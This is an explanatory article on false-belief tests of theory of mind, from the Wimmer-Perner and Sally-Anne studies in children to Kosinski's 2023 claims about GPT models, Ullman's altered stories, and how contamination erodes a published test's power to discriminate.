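# False-belief tests of theory of mind in language models, and how fast a published test of mind stops discriminating

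## What false-belief tests measure and how publication can spoil them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Since the early 1980s, developmental psychologists have studied it in children mainly with the false-belief test. The child hears a story in which a character believes something the child knows to be false, then answers a question about what the character thinks or will do. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pass tests of this kind. Twelve days later another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that the models fail after small changes to the stories. How to interpret both results depends on what the test measures in children and how well it still works once models have trained on its stories and answers.

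### The two classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the test in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells their story. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, where will he look for his chocolate? The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move. Psychologists call this kind of story an unexpected-transfer task.

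Wimmer and Perner tried two such stories on children aged three to nine. According to their paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds who went wrong could still say where the object had started in about 80% of cases. Later in the stories, the character wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to help a friend find it, and the child had to say where he would send them. Children who had correctly pointed to where the character would search also got this right 85% of the time. This is a useful check on the earlier answer, because a child who had only guessed the location would have no particular reason to get the lie right too.

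Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith created the best-known version in 1985, making the task simple enough for children with autism. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) treats it as the standard form. The story has two characters, Sally, who owns a basket, and Anne, who owns a box. Sally drops a marble into the basket before going out, and Anne moves it to the box in her absence. The experimenter then asks three questions, which *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) labels belief, reality and memory. The belief question is where Sally will look for her marble (the basket), the reality question is where the marble is (the box), and the memory question is where it was in the beginning (the basket). Only the belief question bears on theory of mind. Researchers use the other two to check that the child followed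 the story, and they often exclude children who answer them wrong. A harder version asks where Anne thinks Sally will look.

Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer added the Smarties task, an unexpected-contents task, in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). Barreau and Morton describe the procedure in *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (1999). An adult shows a child a Smarties tube and asks what is in it, and the child says Smarties. The adult opens the tube, shows that it holds pencils, puts them back, closes it and asks what the child thought was in it at the start. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils". In another form, the adult asks about someone else's belief. Wellman and co-authors describe a crayon box full of candies and ask what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in it. In the written form that researchers give to language models, a character typically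 reads a misleading label on a closed container.

Children usually begin to pass at about four. Wellman and colleagues pooled 591 experimental conditions from 77 reports and found transfer and contents tasks equally hard. In their main analysis, children up to about three years and five months did worse than chance, children of three years and eight months gave the right answer half the time, and children of four and over did reliably better than chance. Nearly every task offered two options, so guessing would give 50%. Young three-year-olds score lower because most of them say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble really is.

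### Why the belief has to be wrong

The false-belief design answers a problem raised by research on chimpanzees. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and commentators including the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that correct predictions of what another animal will do prove very little. Bloom and German give the example of an observer who knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees someone searching for food. The observer may expect the person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the person believes. Reporting reality and reporting the belief give different answers only when the belief is false.

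False-belief stories have the opposite loophole, because a test-taker who always names the original location, or always repeats the label, passes them all. True-belief controls guard against this with closely matched stories in which the character's belief is correct. For example, Anne moves the marble while Sally watches, so Sally will look in the box. The loophole hardly mattered with three-year-olds, who tend to answer with what is actually true. It matters a great deal for language models, because most published stories of this type end with a character holding a false belief.

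### The older doubt about the test

When Bloom and German published their objection, the test had already generated hundreds of articles and chapters. Half of their objection is that passing takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters through a narrative, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally will look, not where she should look. Part of their evidence comes from tasks that involve no beliefs. In the false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. In the screens task, a marble lies in a box behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket, then asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their trouble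 with Sally may have little to do with beliefs. Older autistic children, however, pass both tasks and still fail Sally-Anne, which points to a specific difficulty with belief.

The other half of the objection is that theory of mind involves more than passing the false-belief task. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw an attractive toy placed on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked for help, they named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent. Children of that age fail the Sally-Anne test, yet they adjust their requests to what a parent knows.

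The evidence on this objection is mixed. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer had already tested whether forgetting, ignorance of what such containers usually hold, or misreading the question could explain the failures, and the younger three-year-olds still failed when the experimenters controlled for each. Wellman and colleagues found that simpler versions of the task raise scores by a similar amount at every age, so children still move from wrong to right answers as they get older. They take this as evidence of a real conceptual change. Barreau and Morton, however, had the experimenter empty the Smarties tube, unseen, into a bag before revealing the contents, to give the child's first belief time to settle into memory. Children then recalled much better what they had thought about the tube, so memory load seems to explain at least part of the failure.

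These arguments are about why young children fail. There was less disagreement about success, and Bloom and German themselves wrote that, while failure isn't necessarily informative, "success is". A two-year-old or a chimpanzee that passed would be big news. The reasoning is sound for both, since neither has an obvious way to keep choosing Sally's basket without some grasp of what Sally believes, and neither has access to Wimmer and Perner's paper.

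### How a published test reaches a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text from websites, books and scientific papers, then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. If the training text contains the Sally-Anne story followed by the word "basket", training makes "basket" more probable after that story and similar ones, even if nobody teaches the model psychology.

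In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models short passages that end with "John looks for the book in the" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible locations.

Few experiments in psychology have been written about as widely as these. A critique of Kosinski's claim, published in Communications of the ACM, reported more than 11,000 citations of the two classic papers, from 1983 and 1987, and found the experiments in at least seven English-language Wikipedia articles. Many papers cite a test without describing it, but textbooks and encyclopaedia entries do, usually with the question, the right answer and the reason. When a test, its items, its answers or discussion of it appear in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can seldom confirm it, and Trott and colleagues consider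 it virtually impossible to detect in closed models.

### What a pass can mean, and what a failure can mean

A model that answers that Sally will look in the basket may be reproducing a story and answer from its training data. Researchers can rule this out by writing new stories for a study, but only until the study is published. Trott and colleagues used passages that some of them had written for a 2023 paper, so the newer models in their sample could in principle have been trained on those passages.

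A model can learn the usual plot and answer of a false-belief test and apply them to a newly worded story it has never seen. Shapira and colleagues illustrate how this could work with two items. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and Mark, who has never seen the bottle, reads the label. In the other, a hard drive of audio files is labeled "video files", and a newly hired engineer, who has never seen the drive, reads the label. The nouns differ, but the sentences match almost step for step in grammar and meaning. A model that has learned the sequence "container, contradictory label, newcomer reads label, newcomer believes label" gets both right.

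An even cruder cue lies in the wording alone and doesn't involve the plot. The Sally-Anne story mentions the basket before the box, so a model that simply preferred the first location mentioned would pass. Trott and colleagues controlled for cues of this type by writing each of their 12 scenarios in 16 versions. They varied which location came first, which came last, whether the character saw the move, and whether the final sentence referred to thinking or looking, and they mentioned each location exactly twice. A model that relied on order of mention would score at chance across the resulting 192 passages.

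The remaining explanation is that the model tracks the character's belief by working out who saw what, and answers from that. If so, its answers should change when Sally watches the move and stay the same when the marble is replaced with a key. Learning from text does not count against this explanation. Trott and colleagues were testing the theory that people, too, develop belief reasoning in part through exposure to language, and 14 of their 41 models did shift in the right direction according to whether the character had seen the move. The best reached 74.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for human readers. These models were small by the standards of 2026, so the gap is weak evidence about the largest systems. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that a model can match people's answers without computing them as people do, so even consistent success leaves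 open how the model reaches its answers. In practice, a single model may also use several of these routes at once, recalling the famous stories and tracking beliefs unreliably in the rest.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may not track beliefs at all, or it may track them but lack another inference that the story requires. Ullman altered published test stories slightly, in ways that should change the right answer. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but is transparent, so a model has to know that people can see into transparent bags to answer correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained only on language have never seen a transparent bag. This is a weak excuse, since ordinary text contains plenty about seeing through glass and plastic, and many newer models also train on images. The general point that these tests require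 more than tracking beliefs is stronger. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* lists extra demands that harder tests introduce, including longer texts, more characters, unfamiliar words and physical reasoning, and recommends that researchers state these demands and add control conditions for them. Bloom and German made the same complaint about testing three-year-olds.

As with children, a researcher can ask the model separately whether someone looking at the transparent bag can tell what is in it. If the model answers yes and still predicts that she expects chocolate, the missing inference no longer explains the failure. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a true-belief story as a baseline for a similar purpose. A model that misses even that one probably has trouble with comprehension, so its false-belief score reveals little about theory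 of mind. Without such controls, template learning and a missing side inference explain a pass on the original story and a failure on the altered one equally well.

### The likelihood ratio

A test discriminates when systems that have the capacity pass it clearly more often than systems that lack it. The likelihood ratio expresses how well it does so:

P(pass | has the capacity) / P(pass | lacks the capacity)

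The vertical bar means "given that". The top is the probability that a system with theory of mind passes, and the bottom is the probability that a system without it passes. The odds one should give to theory of mind after a pass are the odds one gave before it, multiplied by this ratio. A pass is strong evidence of theory of mind if the ratio is large, and no evidence if the ratio is one.

Children who do not grasp false belief tend to name the real location, so they pass less often than a guesser would. This tendency, which is peculiar to children, kept the denominator low. The numerator was also reduced, because side demands make some capable children fail. Bloom and German's remark about success and failure follows from these two facts, since they make a pass informative and a failure much less so.

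Exposure to the published test raises the denominator, the chance that a system passes without being able to track beliefs. Such a system would once have answered "box", but now answers "basket" by recalling the answer or following a template. The numerator hardly changes, because a system that can track beliefs would have passed anyway. The ratio therefore falls towards one, even though the test's wording has not changed and every pass is still a correct answer. Eventually nearly every system tested scores close to 100%, which researchers call the ceiling, and the scores no longer distinguish between systems.

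Newly written items lower the pass rate of models without theory of mind only by as much as recall had raised it. Altered stories can lower it further, because the familiar template now gives the wrong answer. However, any side inference these stories require also lowers the pass rate of models with theory of mind. Whether altered stories discriminate better depends on which pass rate falls by the larger proportion.

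The ratio is harder to estimate for language models than for children. Child psychologists could compare test results with a child's age and other behavior, which is how Bloom and German could argue that ordinary three-year-olds understand other minds even though they fail the test. No comparable independent evidence separates language models that have theory of mind from those that lack it. Any figure for the denominator has to come from a stand-in, such as older models that hardly anyone credits with theory of mind, or the same model's answers after someone has altered the story.

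## Kosinski's 2023 report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed

A few months before Kosinski's report, two teams tested GPT-3, OpenAI's family of language models before ChatGPT, on Sally-Anne-style stories. Both found it worse than people at working out what a character would think.

### GPT-3's scores in 2022

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of short stories that a program assembles from random names, rooms, objects and containers, with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 90–100% on questions about where an object was or had been. It never scored above 60% on questions about where a character would look, or where one character thought another would look. It scored 55% on a second test, SocialIQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions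 in everyday situations. That was more than 30 percentage points below people.

ToMi mixes stories in which the character sees an object being moved with stories in which she doesn't. When the prompt included only a few worked examples, davinci tended to name the object's final location, which is correct only if the character saw the move.

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the other study, introduced the balanced passages that the later comparison of 41 models reused. A newer GPT-3 model, davinci-002, scored 74.5%, about eight points below the human readers. The size of that gap depends on which participants are included. The team recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613, excluding most of the others because they could not correctly say where the object had been at the start and the end. Among everyone who at least named one of the two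 locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the model's. The team considers the smaller group a better estimate of how attentive readers perform, which seems right, since most of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither location.

Trott and colleagues also found that ending a passage with "Sean thinks the book is in the" pushed the model towards the original location, while ending it with "Sean goes to get the book from the" pushed it towards the real one. Apparently the word "thinks" is a hint, learnable from ordinary text, that the belief is false.

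### Forty new stories

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's business school, had tried Smarties-type stories on early GPT models. The models did badly and he put the project on hold, according to *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023). In January 2023 he tried again with newer models, which got the stories right. He posted the results on 4 February as a preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023). In March he revised it to include GPT-4, and after further revisions he renamed it *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

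Kosinski expected that the models' training data included the classic stories, so he had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new unexpected-contents stories and 20 new unexpected-transfer stories. These stories used new wording but kept the traditional plots.

These models continue text, so Kosinski tested them with unfinished sentences whose next word would reveal the answer. Each story had three such prompts, one to check whether the model had followed the facts and two about the character's belief. He reset the model after every prompt so that no answer could influence another, and set it to give its most probable continuation. He also recorded the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong words.

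In one contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. In the first prompt, Sam opens the bag and can see what it is full of, and the model has to name the contents. Davinci-003, the November 2022 model that Kosinski calls GPT-3.5, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99% and "popcorn" 0%.

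Kosinski recognized that mentioning a belief might suggest that the belief is false, the effect Trott and colleagues had measured. His third prompt therefore leaves out "believes" and reads, "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". With this prompt, "chocolate" got 82% and "popcorn" 14%. The drop from 99% would fit the idea that "believes" partly accounted for the earlier result, though one story can't establish that.

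In a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back, not knowing what happened. GPT-3.5 completed "The cat jumps out of the" with "box" with 100% probability. It completed "John thinks that the cat is in the" with "basket" with 98% probability, and did the same when the prompt asked where John would look. It then added, unprompted, that John would not find the cat there and would try the box next.

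Each story also had a reversed version, in which the bag holds chocolate and the label says "popcorn", or the cat ends up in the basket. A model solved a task only if it answered all three prompts correctly in both versions. A model that picked at random between the two words would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six answers right. The reversal also exposes a model that favors the word "chocolate" regardless of the story.

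### Scrambling and sentence-by-sentence tracking

In one of two further checks on the example stories, Kosinski shuffled the words of each story at random 10,000 times and followed each jumble with the original prompts. GPT-3.5 answered all three prompts correctly for 11% of the jumbled cat stories and about 3% of the jumbled popcorn stories, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picking. It answered "popcorn" to all three prompts for nearly half of the popcorn jumbles.

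The models' failure on shuffled stories shows that the stories' vocabulary alone does not produce the answers, but it rules out little else. Shuffling destroys both the facts of a story and its familiar plot, so a model that tracks beliefs and one that had only learned the template would both fail.

In the second, more informative check, Kosinski fed GPT-3.5 the story one sentence at a time and repeated the prompts after each addition. He extended the cat story so that Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The probability GPT-3.5 assigned to John looking in the basket rose to 80% when John put the cat there, and fell to 10% when Mark moved it to the box in front of him. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved it while John was away.

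Two simple rules cannot produce that pattern. A model that always chose the place where John last put the cat would not have changed its answer after Mark's first move, and one that always chose the latest location in the text would have changed its answer after Mark's second move. The pattern also covers moments when John's belief is true. But Kosinski reported this analysis for one story of each type, and it did not count towards the scores.

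In the popcorn story, after GPT-3.5 had read that the bag was labelled "chocolate" and that Sam had never seen it, "popcorn" and "chocolate" were about equally probable. The probability of "chocolate" jumped to about 80% only once the text stated that Sam could not see inside. The cat story likewise states that John doesn't know what happened. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to work out from Sally's absence that she doesn't know, so Kosinski's stories stated some of what the model would otherwise have had to infer.

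Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher, accepted that language models can keep track of variables in simple stories, but objected that calling this theory of mind "is vast over-interpretation", as HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?* reports. Her distinction is hard to draw for the cat story, since keeping track of where John last saw the cat is most of what attributing a belief to him requires. Her objection is stronger against the general claim that the models have theory of mind, which also covers desires, emotions and much messier situations.

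### The scores and the ages of children

| Model | Release | Solved, February version | Children's level, February | Solved, March version | Children's level, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 | May 2020 | about 30% | below age 5 | about 40% | age 3½ |
| davinci-002 | January 2022 | 70% | age 7 | 70% | age 6 |
| davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | November 2022 | 92–93% | age 9 | 90% | age 7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not tested | | 95% | above age 7 |

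GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved almost none of the tasks. In the February version of the paper, GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks.

The age labels were the most widely repeated part of Kosinski's result and the least stable. Between February and March, GPT-3.5's reported level fell from that of a nine-year-old to that of a seven-year-old, though its score hardly changed, because Kosinski switched the study of children he used for comparison. In February he took the children's scores from a 2012 paper, and in March from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. A 43% pass rate corresponded to five-year-olds in the first version and three-and-a-half-year-olds in the second.

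The comparison between models and children also mixes different kinds of score. Kosinski argued, fairly, that his format was harder than the children's, since the models had no puppets or pictures, had to solve several variants and had to produce the answer instead of choosing it. But a three-and-a-half-year-old who is right 43% of the time on a two-way question is doing worse than guessing, while a model that solves 40% of tasks under the six-answer rule is doing far better than guessing.

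### No story with a true belief

The character ends up wrong in all forty scored stories, so a model could answer the belief questions correctly by assuming the character is always wrong. True-belief controls are meant to rule this out. The reversed versions don't, because swapping the label and the contents also swaps the right answers. Kosinski added true-belief controls later in 2023, and the scores fell.

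Both of the 2022 studies included true-belief stories. Sap and colleagues used 1,342 ToMi questions about mental states, and the belief was true in 778 of them, so a model that always assumed the character's belief was outdated would have scored 42%. On 30 March 2023 they added an appendix with results for newer models, in which GPT-4 answered 59% of a sample of these questions correctly. In the same month it solved 95% of Kosinski's tasks. Some of that difference must come from ToMi's other demands, such as its distracting sentences and its questions about what one character thinks another believes, so the 59% does not show that GPT-4 was merely assuming the character was wrong. But the verdict on GPT-4 depended heavily on which false-belief test was used.

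Davinci-002 allows a closer comparison because Trott and colleagues had also tested it. It answered 74.5% of their passages correctly. At that accuracy, it would have solved about 31% of Kosinski's tasks if its answers to the four belief prompts in each task were independent. It solved 70%. Answers about the same story are not independent, so 31% is a rough figure and probably too low. Even so, Kosinski's stories were probably easier for the model. Two plausible reasons are that they included no true beliefs and that they stated ignorance explicitly.

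### The claim and its reception

Kosinski concluded that an ability like theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. He reasoned that human language is full of characters with differing beliefs, so representing those beliefs would help a model predict text. He compared the ability to counting, which image-processing models had learned without anyone intending it. He found no sign that OpenAI had deliberately built theory of mind into its models, and no research showing that anyone knew how to.

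Kosinski also suggested that GPT-3.5 might instead have solved the tests without theory of mind, by finding unknown regularities in language. In that case, psychologists would have to re-examine the tests for humans too.

Kosinski's suggestion that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously is the hardest part of his report to check. He wrote that performance grew with the models' complexity and publication date, but the three davinci models in his table have the same estimated size, about 175 billion parameters. Something other than size, most likely training, therefore raised the score from 40% to 90%. According to Sap and colleagues, OpenAI had fine-tuned davinci-002 to follow instructions and trained davinci-003 further on human feedback. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the training data for outsiders to tell whether it included false-belief stories.

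Much of the early coverage was less careful than the preprint. The headline of Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) dropped the preprint's "may", and the article repeated the comparison with nine-year-olds, though it also gave the rival explanation. In late March, Whang's New York Times article *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* (2023), subtitled *Have AI Chatbots Developed Theory of Mind*, reported the new scores of 90% and 95% but framed the claim as a question. Discover's coverage was more skeptical by May, when Cottier's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* (2023) quoted Ullman as saying that the claim, if true, would be "a watershed moment", and then described how he and others had confused the same models.

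Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in Communications of the ACM within two weeks of the preprint. They accepted Kosinski's data but disputed what it meant. They argued that GPT-3 was probably matching the test against its training material, because the classic experiments are so widely described. They also gave examples of ChatGPT failing. In one, somebody moves Anne's bookmark while she is away, and ChatGPT did not recognize that she would expect to find it where she had left it.

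Marcus and Davis's argument does not address the newness of Kosinski's stories, which was the defense he gave Gilson. A few chosen failures are also weak evidence of how often a model fails, and Marcus and Davis make much the same complaint elsewhere in the article about someone else's six examples. But a story with new names and containers can still have an old plot, and the system failed even on the bookmark story, whose plot is almost identical to Sally-Anne. As Marcus and Davis were preparing to post their reply, they found that Ullman had just published a whole set of such cases.

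## Ullman's eight altered stories and Kosinski's revised test

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, posted his reply to Kosinski on 16 February 2023. He took two of the forty stories, one about a popcorn bag labeled "chocolate" and one about a cat that Mark moves from the basket to the box, and rewrote each in four ways. He then had davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that had solved about nine in ten of the original tasks, complete the same kinds of unfinished sentence for the new versions. Each small change either removes the reason for the character's mistake or shifts the question to a character who never made one, so a model that works out beliefs from who saw what should change its answer.

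### The eight changes

| Story | What Ullman changed | What a reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn and believes the bag holds popcorn |
| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | She learns nothing from the label and has no reason to expect chocolate |
| Popcorn bag | A friend whom Sam trusts warns her about the label | She believes the friend and expects popcorn |
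| Popcorn bag | Sam wrote the label herself | The label does not mislead her, and she expects popcorn |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | John sees the cat in the box when he comes back |
| Cat | The cat is "on" the containers, not "in" them | John sees the cat on the box when he comes back |
| Cat | Mark phones John about the move | John knows that the cat is in the box |
| Cat | The prompts ask about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark knows that the cat is in the box |

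Davinci-003 failed on all eight stories, though not on every prompt. For the transparent bag, Ullman deleted the sentence saying that Sam cannot see inside and added, "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside." The model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 95%, compared with 99% for the original story. It passed the second belief prompt, in which Sam is delighted with the bag and the model has to fill in what she loves eating, by answering popcorn. The two completions are inconsistent, because Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate but is delighted with it because she loves popcorn.

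The last alteration keeps the events the same, but Mark comes back to the room with John, and the prompts ask where Mark thinks the cat is and where he will look for it. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so the correct answer to both is "box". Davinci-003 completed "Mark thinks that the cat is in the" with "basket" at 99%. For "Mark will look for the cat in the", it gave "basket" 54% and "box" 43%. The story also says that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. A careless reader might take this to mean that Mark has lost track of the cat, but nothing happened to the cat after he left.

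In both stories, the prompt that names a mental state ("believes", "thinks") produced the worse answer. Trott and colleagues had found the same effect in an earlier GPT-3 model. Some of davinci-003's poor performance may therefore come from the word in the prompt rather than the story. It still counts against the model, because a reader who tracks beliefs gives the same answer to both prompts.

Kosinski later called all eight of Ullman's versions true-belief scenarios, but only seven are. In the other, Sam cannot read and has no grounds for any belief about what is in the bag, so neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a correct completion. The most one can ask is that the model no longer be confident about "chocolate".

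Ullman also published a correction about a double space. A language model receives text as tokens, and an extra space can change the tokens and therefore the model's probabilities. This is one reason to be careful with any percentage from a single prompt, including the ones above.

### Why one failure might outweigh many successes

Ullman knew that eight failures on two stories are a thin basis for a general claim about a model, but he argues that averages are the wrong thing to look at. In his example, somebody claims that a machine has learned to multiply, and the machine gets most products right. A few failures on ordinary products should outweigh the good average, because a machine that had learned the procedure should not miss them.

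Two years later, Ullman, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa described in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* what such a machine might be doing. It keeps a table of pairs of numbers with their products, and whenever it gets a pair wrong, somebody adds that pair to the table. Its score rises, but it never multiplies anything. An outside observer can detect the table only when the machine gets a pair wrong because nobody has entered it yet, which is why Ullman looked for wrong answers.

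Ullman reverses Bloom and German's rule that a child's success on the test is informative and a failure much less so. A language model has been trained on text that includes the test and has several ways to pass without tracking beliefs, so a pass is weak evidence, and Ullman gives more weight to failure.

The argument also depends on the premise that a system with theory of mind would rarely fail the altered stories. If capable systems often fail them, failure is weak evidence too. Ullman called his changes trivial and assumed that people would cope with them, as he and his co-authors later conceded. They cite *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 comparison of GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people, as evidence that people also do worse on altered stories, though still clearly better than the models. They recommend testing people on the same items instead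 of assuming a perfect score.

That concession weakens the multiplication analogy but doesn't refute it. People who know how to multiply also make slips. Davinci-003's answers were telling because it kept 95% of its confidence in chocolate when the bag became transparent, as if the added sentence were not there. A person who slips on the transparent bag has probably read too fast. Still, we need to measure how often people make that slip before we can say how much a model's failure shows.

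Ullman also recommended starting from skepticism. People readily see minds where there are none, in clouds, the wind and germs, and he thought that language models invite the same mistake. So he would start from a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind, rather than treat both possibilities as equally likely. His own answer to whether theory of mind had emerged was "Probably not." In terms of the likelihood ratio, his presumption is a claim about the odds before the test. Somebody who started from even odds could accept all eight of his results and still be less sure than he was that the model lacked theory of mind.

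### The generator he refused to publish

Ullman anticipated the objection that he had supplied only a handful of examples and no systematic test. He listed principles a program could use to produce altered stories in bulk: change what a character can perceive, add testimony from someone the character trusts, and ask about the beliefs of everyone in the story. He chose not to write the program, arguing that once a generator or benchmark exists, a model can train on its output and pass.

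Besides leaked answers, Ullman worried about models that learn by covering the space of possible stories more and more densely, without ever learning to reason about beliefs. A complete list of the cases such a model gets wrong would help it fill the gaps. It would then do better on future stories, but researchers still wouldn't know whether it reasons about beliefs. In a footnote, Ullman admitted that his own paper was "likely shooting future researchers in the foot", and apologized.

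In their 2025 paper, Hu, Sosa and Ullman call one form of this problem "training away". A researcher shows that a commercial model fails certain stories, the developer updates the model, and it then passes them. These updates can also use test items that researchers sent to the model through the company's interface. Because the model appears to be the same one, the improvement looks like progress in reasoning. The three recommend testing models with openly available parameters, because nobody can quietly change a copy a researcher has already downloaded.

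Because Ullman refused to provide a generator, he had no failure rate, only eight cases he had chosen wanting the model to fail. His refusal also gave the test only limited protection from exposure. He had published the eight stories and the principles behind them, and within months other researchers applied the same changes to a whole set of stories. A researcher who wants both a measured rate and an unexposed test can generate the stories and keep them private, but then outsiders have to take the result on trust.

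### Kosinski's objections

Kosinski responded in revised versions of his paper. Ullman had used two of the forty tasks, and Kosinski's first objection was that claims about a model's performance, whether failure or success, need systematic evidence and statistics. He compared the tasks a model cannot solve to white swans and the tasks it can solve to black ones. A few white swans, he argued, do not prove that there are no black swans or show the proportion of each.

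The swan comparison is correct about proportions, and later summaries have sometimes missed the point. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Ullman found significantly worse accuracies after small variations, but eight hand-picked stories cannot give a useful measure of accuracy. The comparison is weaker as a reply to Ullman's argument. He was asking how davinci-003 completed false-belief stories, and was not disputing that it could complete many of them correctly. For that question, a matched pair of stories is better evidence than a random sample. If the model gives the same answer whether or not Sam can see into the bag, then its correct answer to the original story probably did not depend on what Sam could see. Two stories are enough to raise that suspicion about the other thirty-eight, though not to confirm it.

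Kosinski's second, statistical objection is that an experiment can reject the hypothesis that a model lacks an ability, or fail to reject it, but cannot prove it. Similarly, a flock of only white swans would not prove that black swans don't exist. This is true of every negative claim in science, and Ullman had not claimed proof. His "probably" was a judgment about which explanation was simpler.

The third objection is that a test may require knowledge unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Kosinski recalls an intelligence-test item that underprivileged children failed because they did not know what a regatta was. He suggests that davinci-003 may similarly have failed the transparent-container stories because it did not understand transparency, rather than because it lacked theory of mind.

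This is a sound general caution, which Ullman and his co-authors repeat in 2025, but it seems a weak explanation of the popcorn result. Ullman added in the same sentence that you can see what is inside, so the story explains the word "transparent". Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later replaced "transparent" with "see-through" in stories of this kind, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did any better. The objection also covers only two of the eight alterations. It doesn't apply to a trusted friend's warning, a phone call, or the question of where Mark will look for a cat that he moved himself.

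### Sixteen prompts for each story

Kosinski's more substantial reply was a new test. He posted revised versions of the paper in August and November 2023, both in response to journal reviewers, and the final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in autumn 2024. He credited Ullman, among others, with exposing shortcomings, which helped him improve the method.

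Each of the forty tasks now has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four, in which the label and contents, or the two locations, are swapped. Each scenario comes with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task. Choosing at random between the two words would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average.

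The three controls for the popcorn story work as follows.

- Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label.
- The label is correct, so that it reads "popcorn" on a bag of popcorn.
- A cousin phones Sam and warns her to disregard the label because the bag really holds popcorn, and Sam believes the cousin.

In one version of the cat story, John is present when Mark moves the cat. In another, Mark phones John afterwards to tell him about the move, and John believes him. In a third, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the same basket.

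The controls catch different shortcuts. A model that always repeats the label passes the false-belief story and the correct-label story, but fails when Sam has looked inside or heard from her cousin. A model that always names the place where John left the cat passes the story in which Mark puts it back, but fails when John watches the move or gets the call. A model that always attributes a false belief to the character fails every control. The phone calls closely resemble two of Ullman's alterations, the trusted friend and the call from Mark, so Kosinski's test now applied Ullman's objection to all forty tasks.

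Kosinski's revised test also applied something like Ullman's outlier rule. Under the new scoring, a model fails a task if it gets even one of 16 answers wrong. Kosinski had argued against drawing conclusions from a few failures, but his own scoring does so within each task. The reasoning is the same as Ullman's, that a model that tracks Sam's belief should give the right answer in all eight scenarios.

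The reviewers also asked for changes to the stories, and some of these matter as much as the controls. The cat story no longer states that John doesn't know what happened. He comes home and wants to play with the cat, and the model has to infer his ignorance from his absence. Mark and John now close the containers, so John can't see the cat from the door. The popcorn story now says that Sam doesn't open the bag or look inside, where it used to say "She cannot see what is inside the bag."

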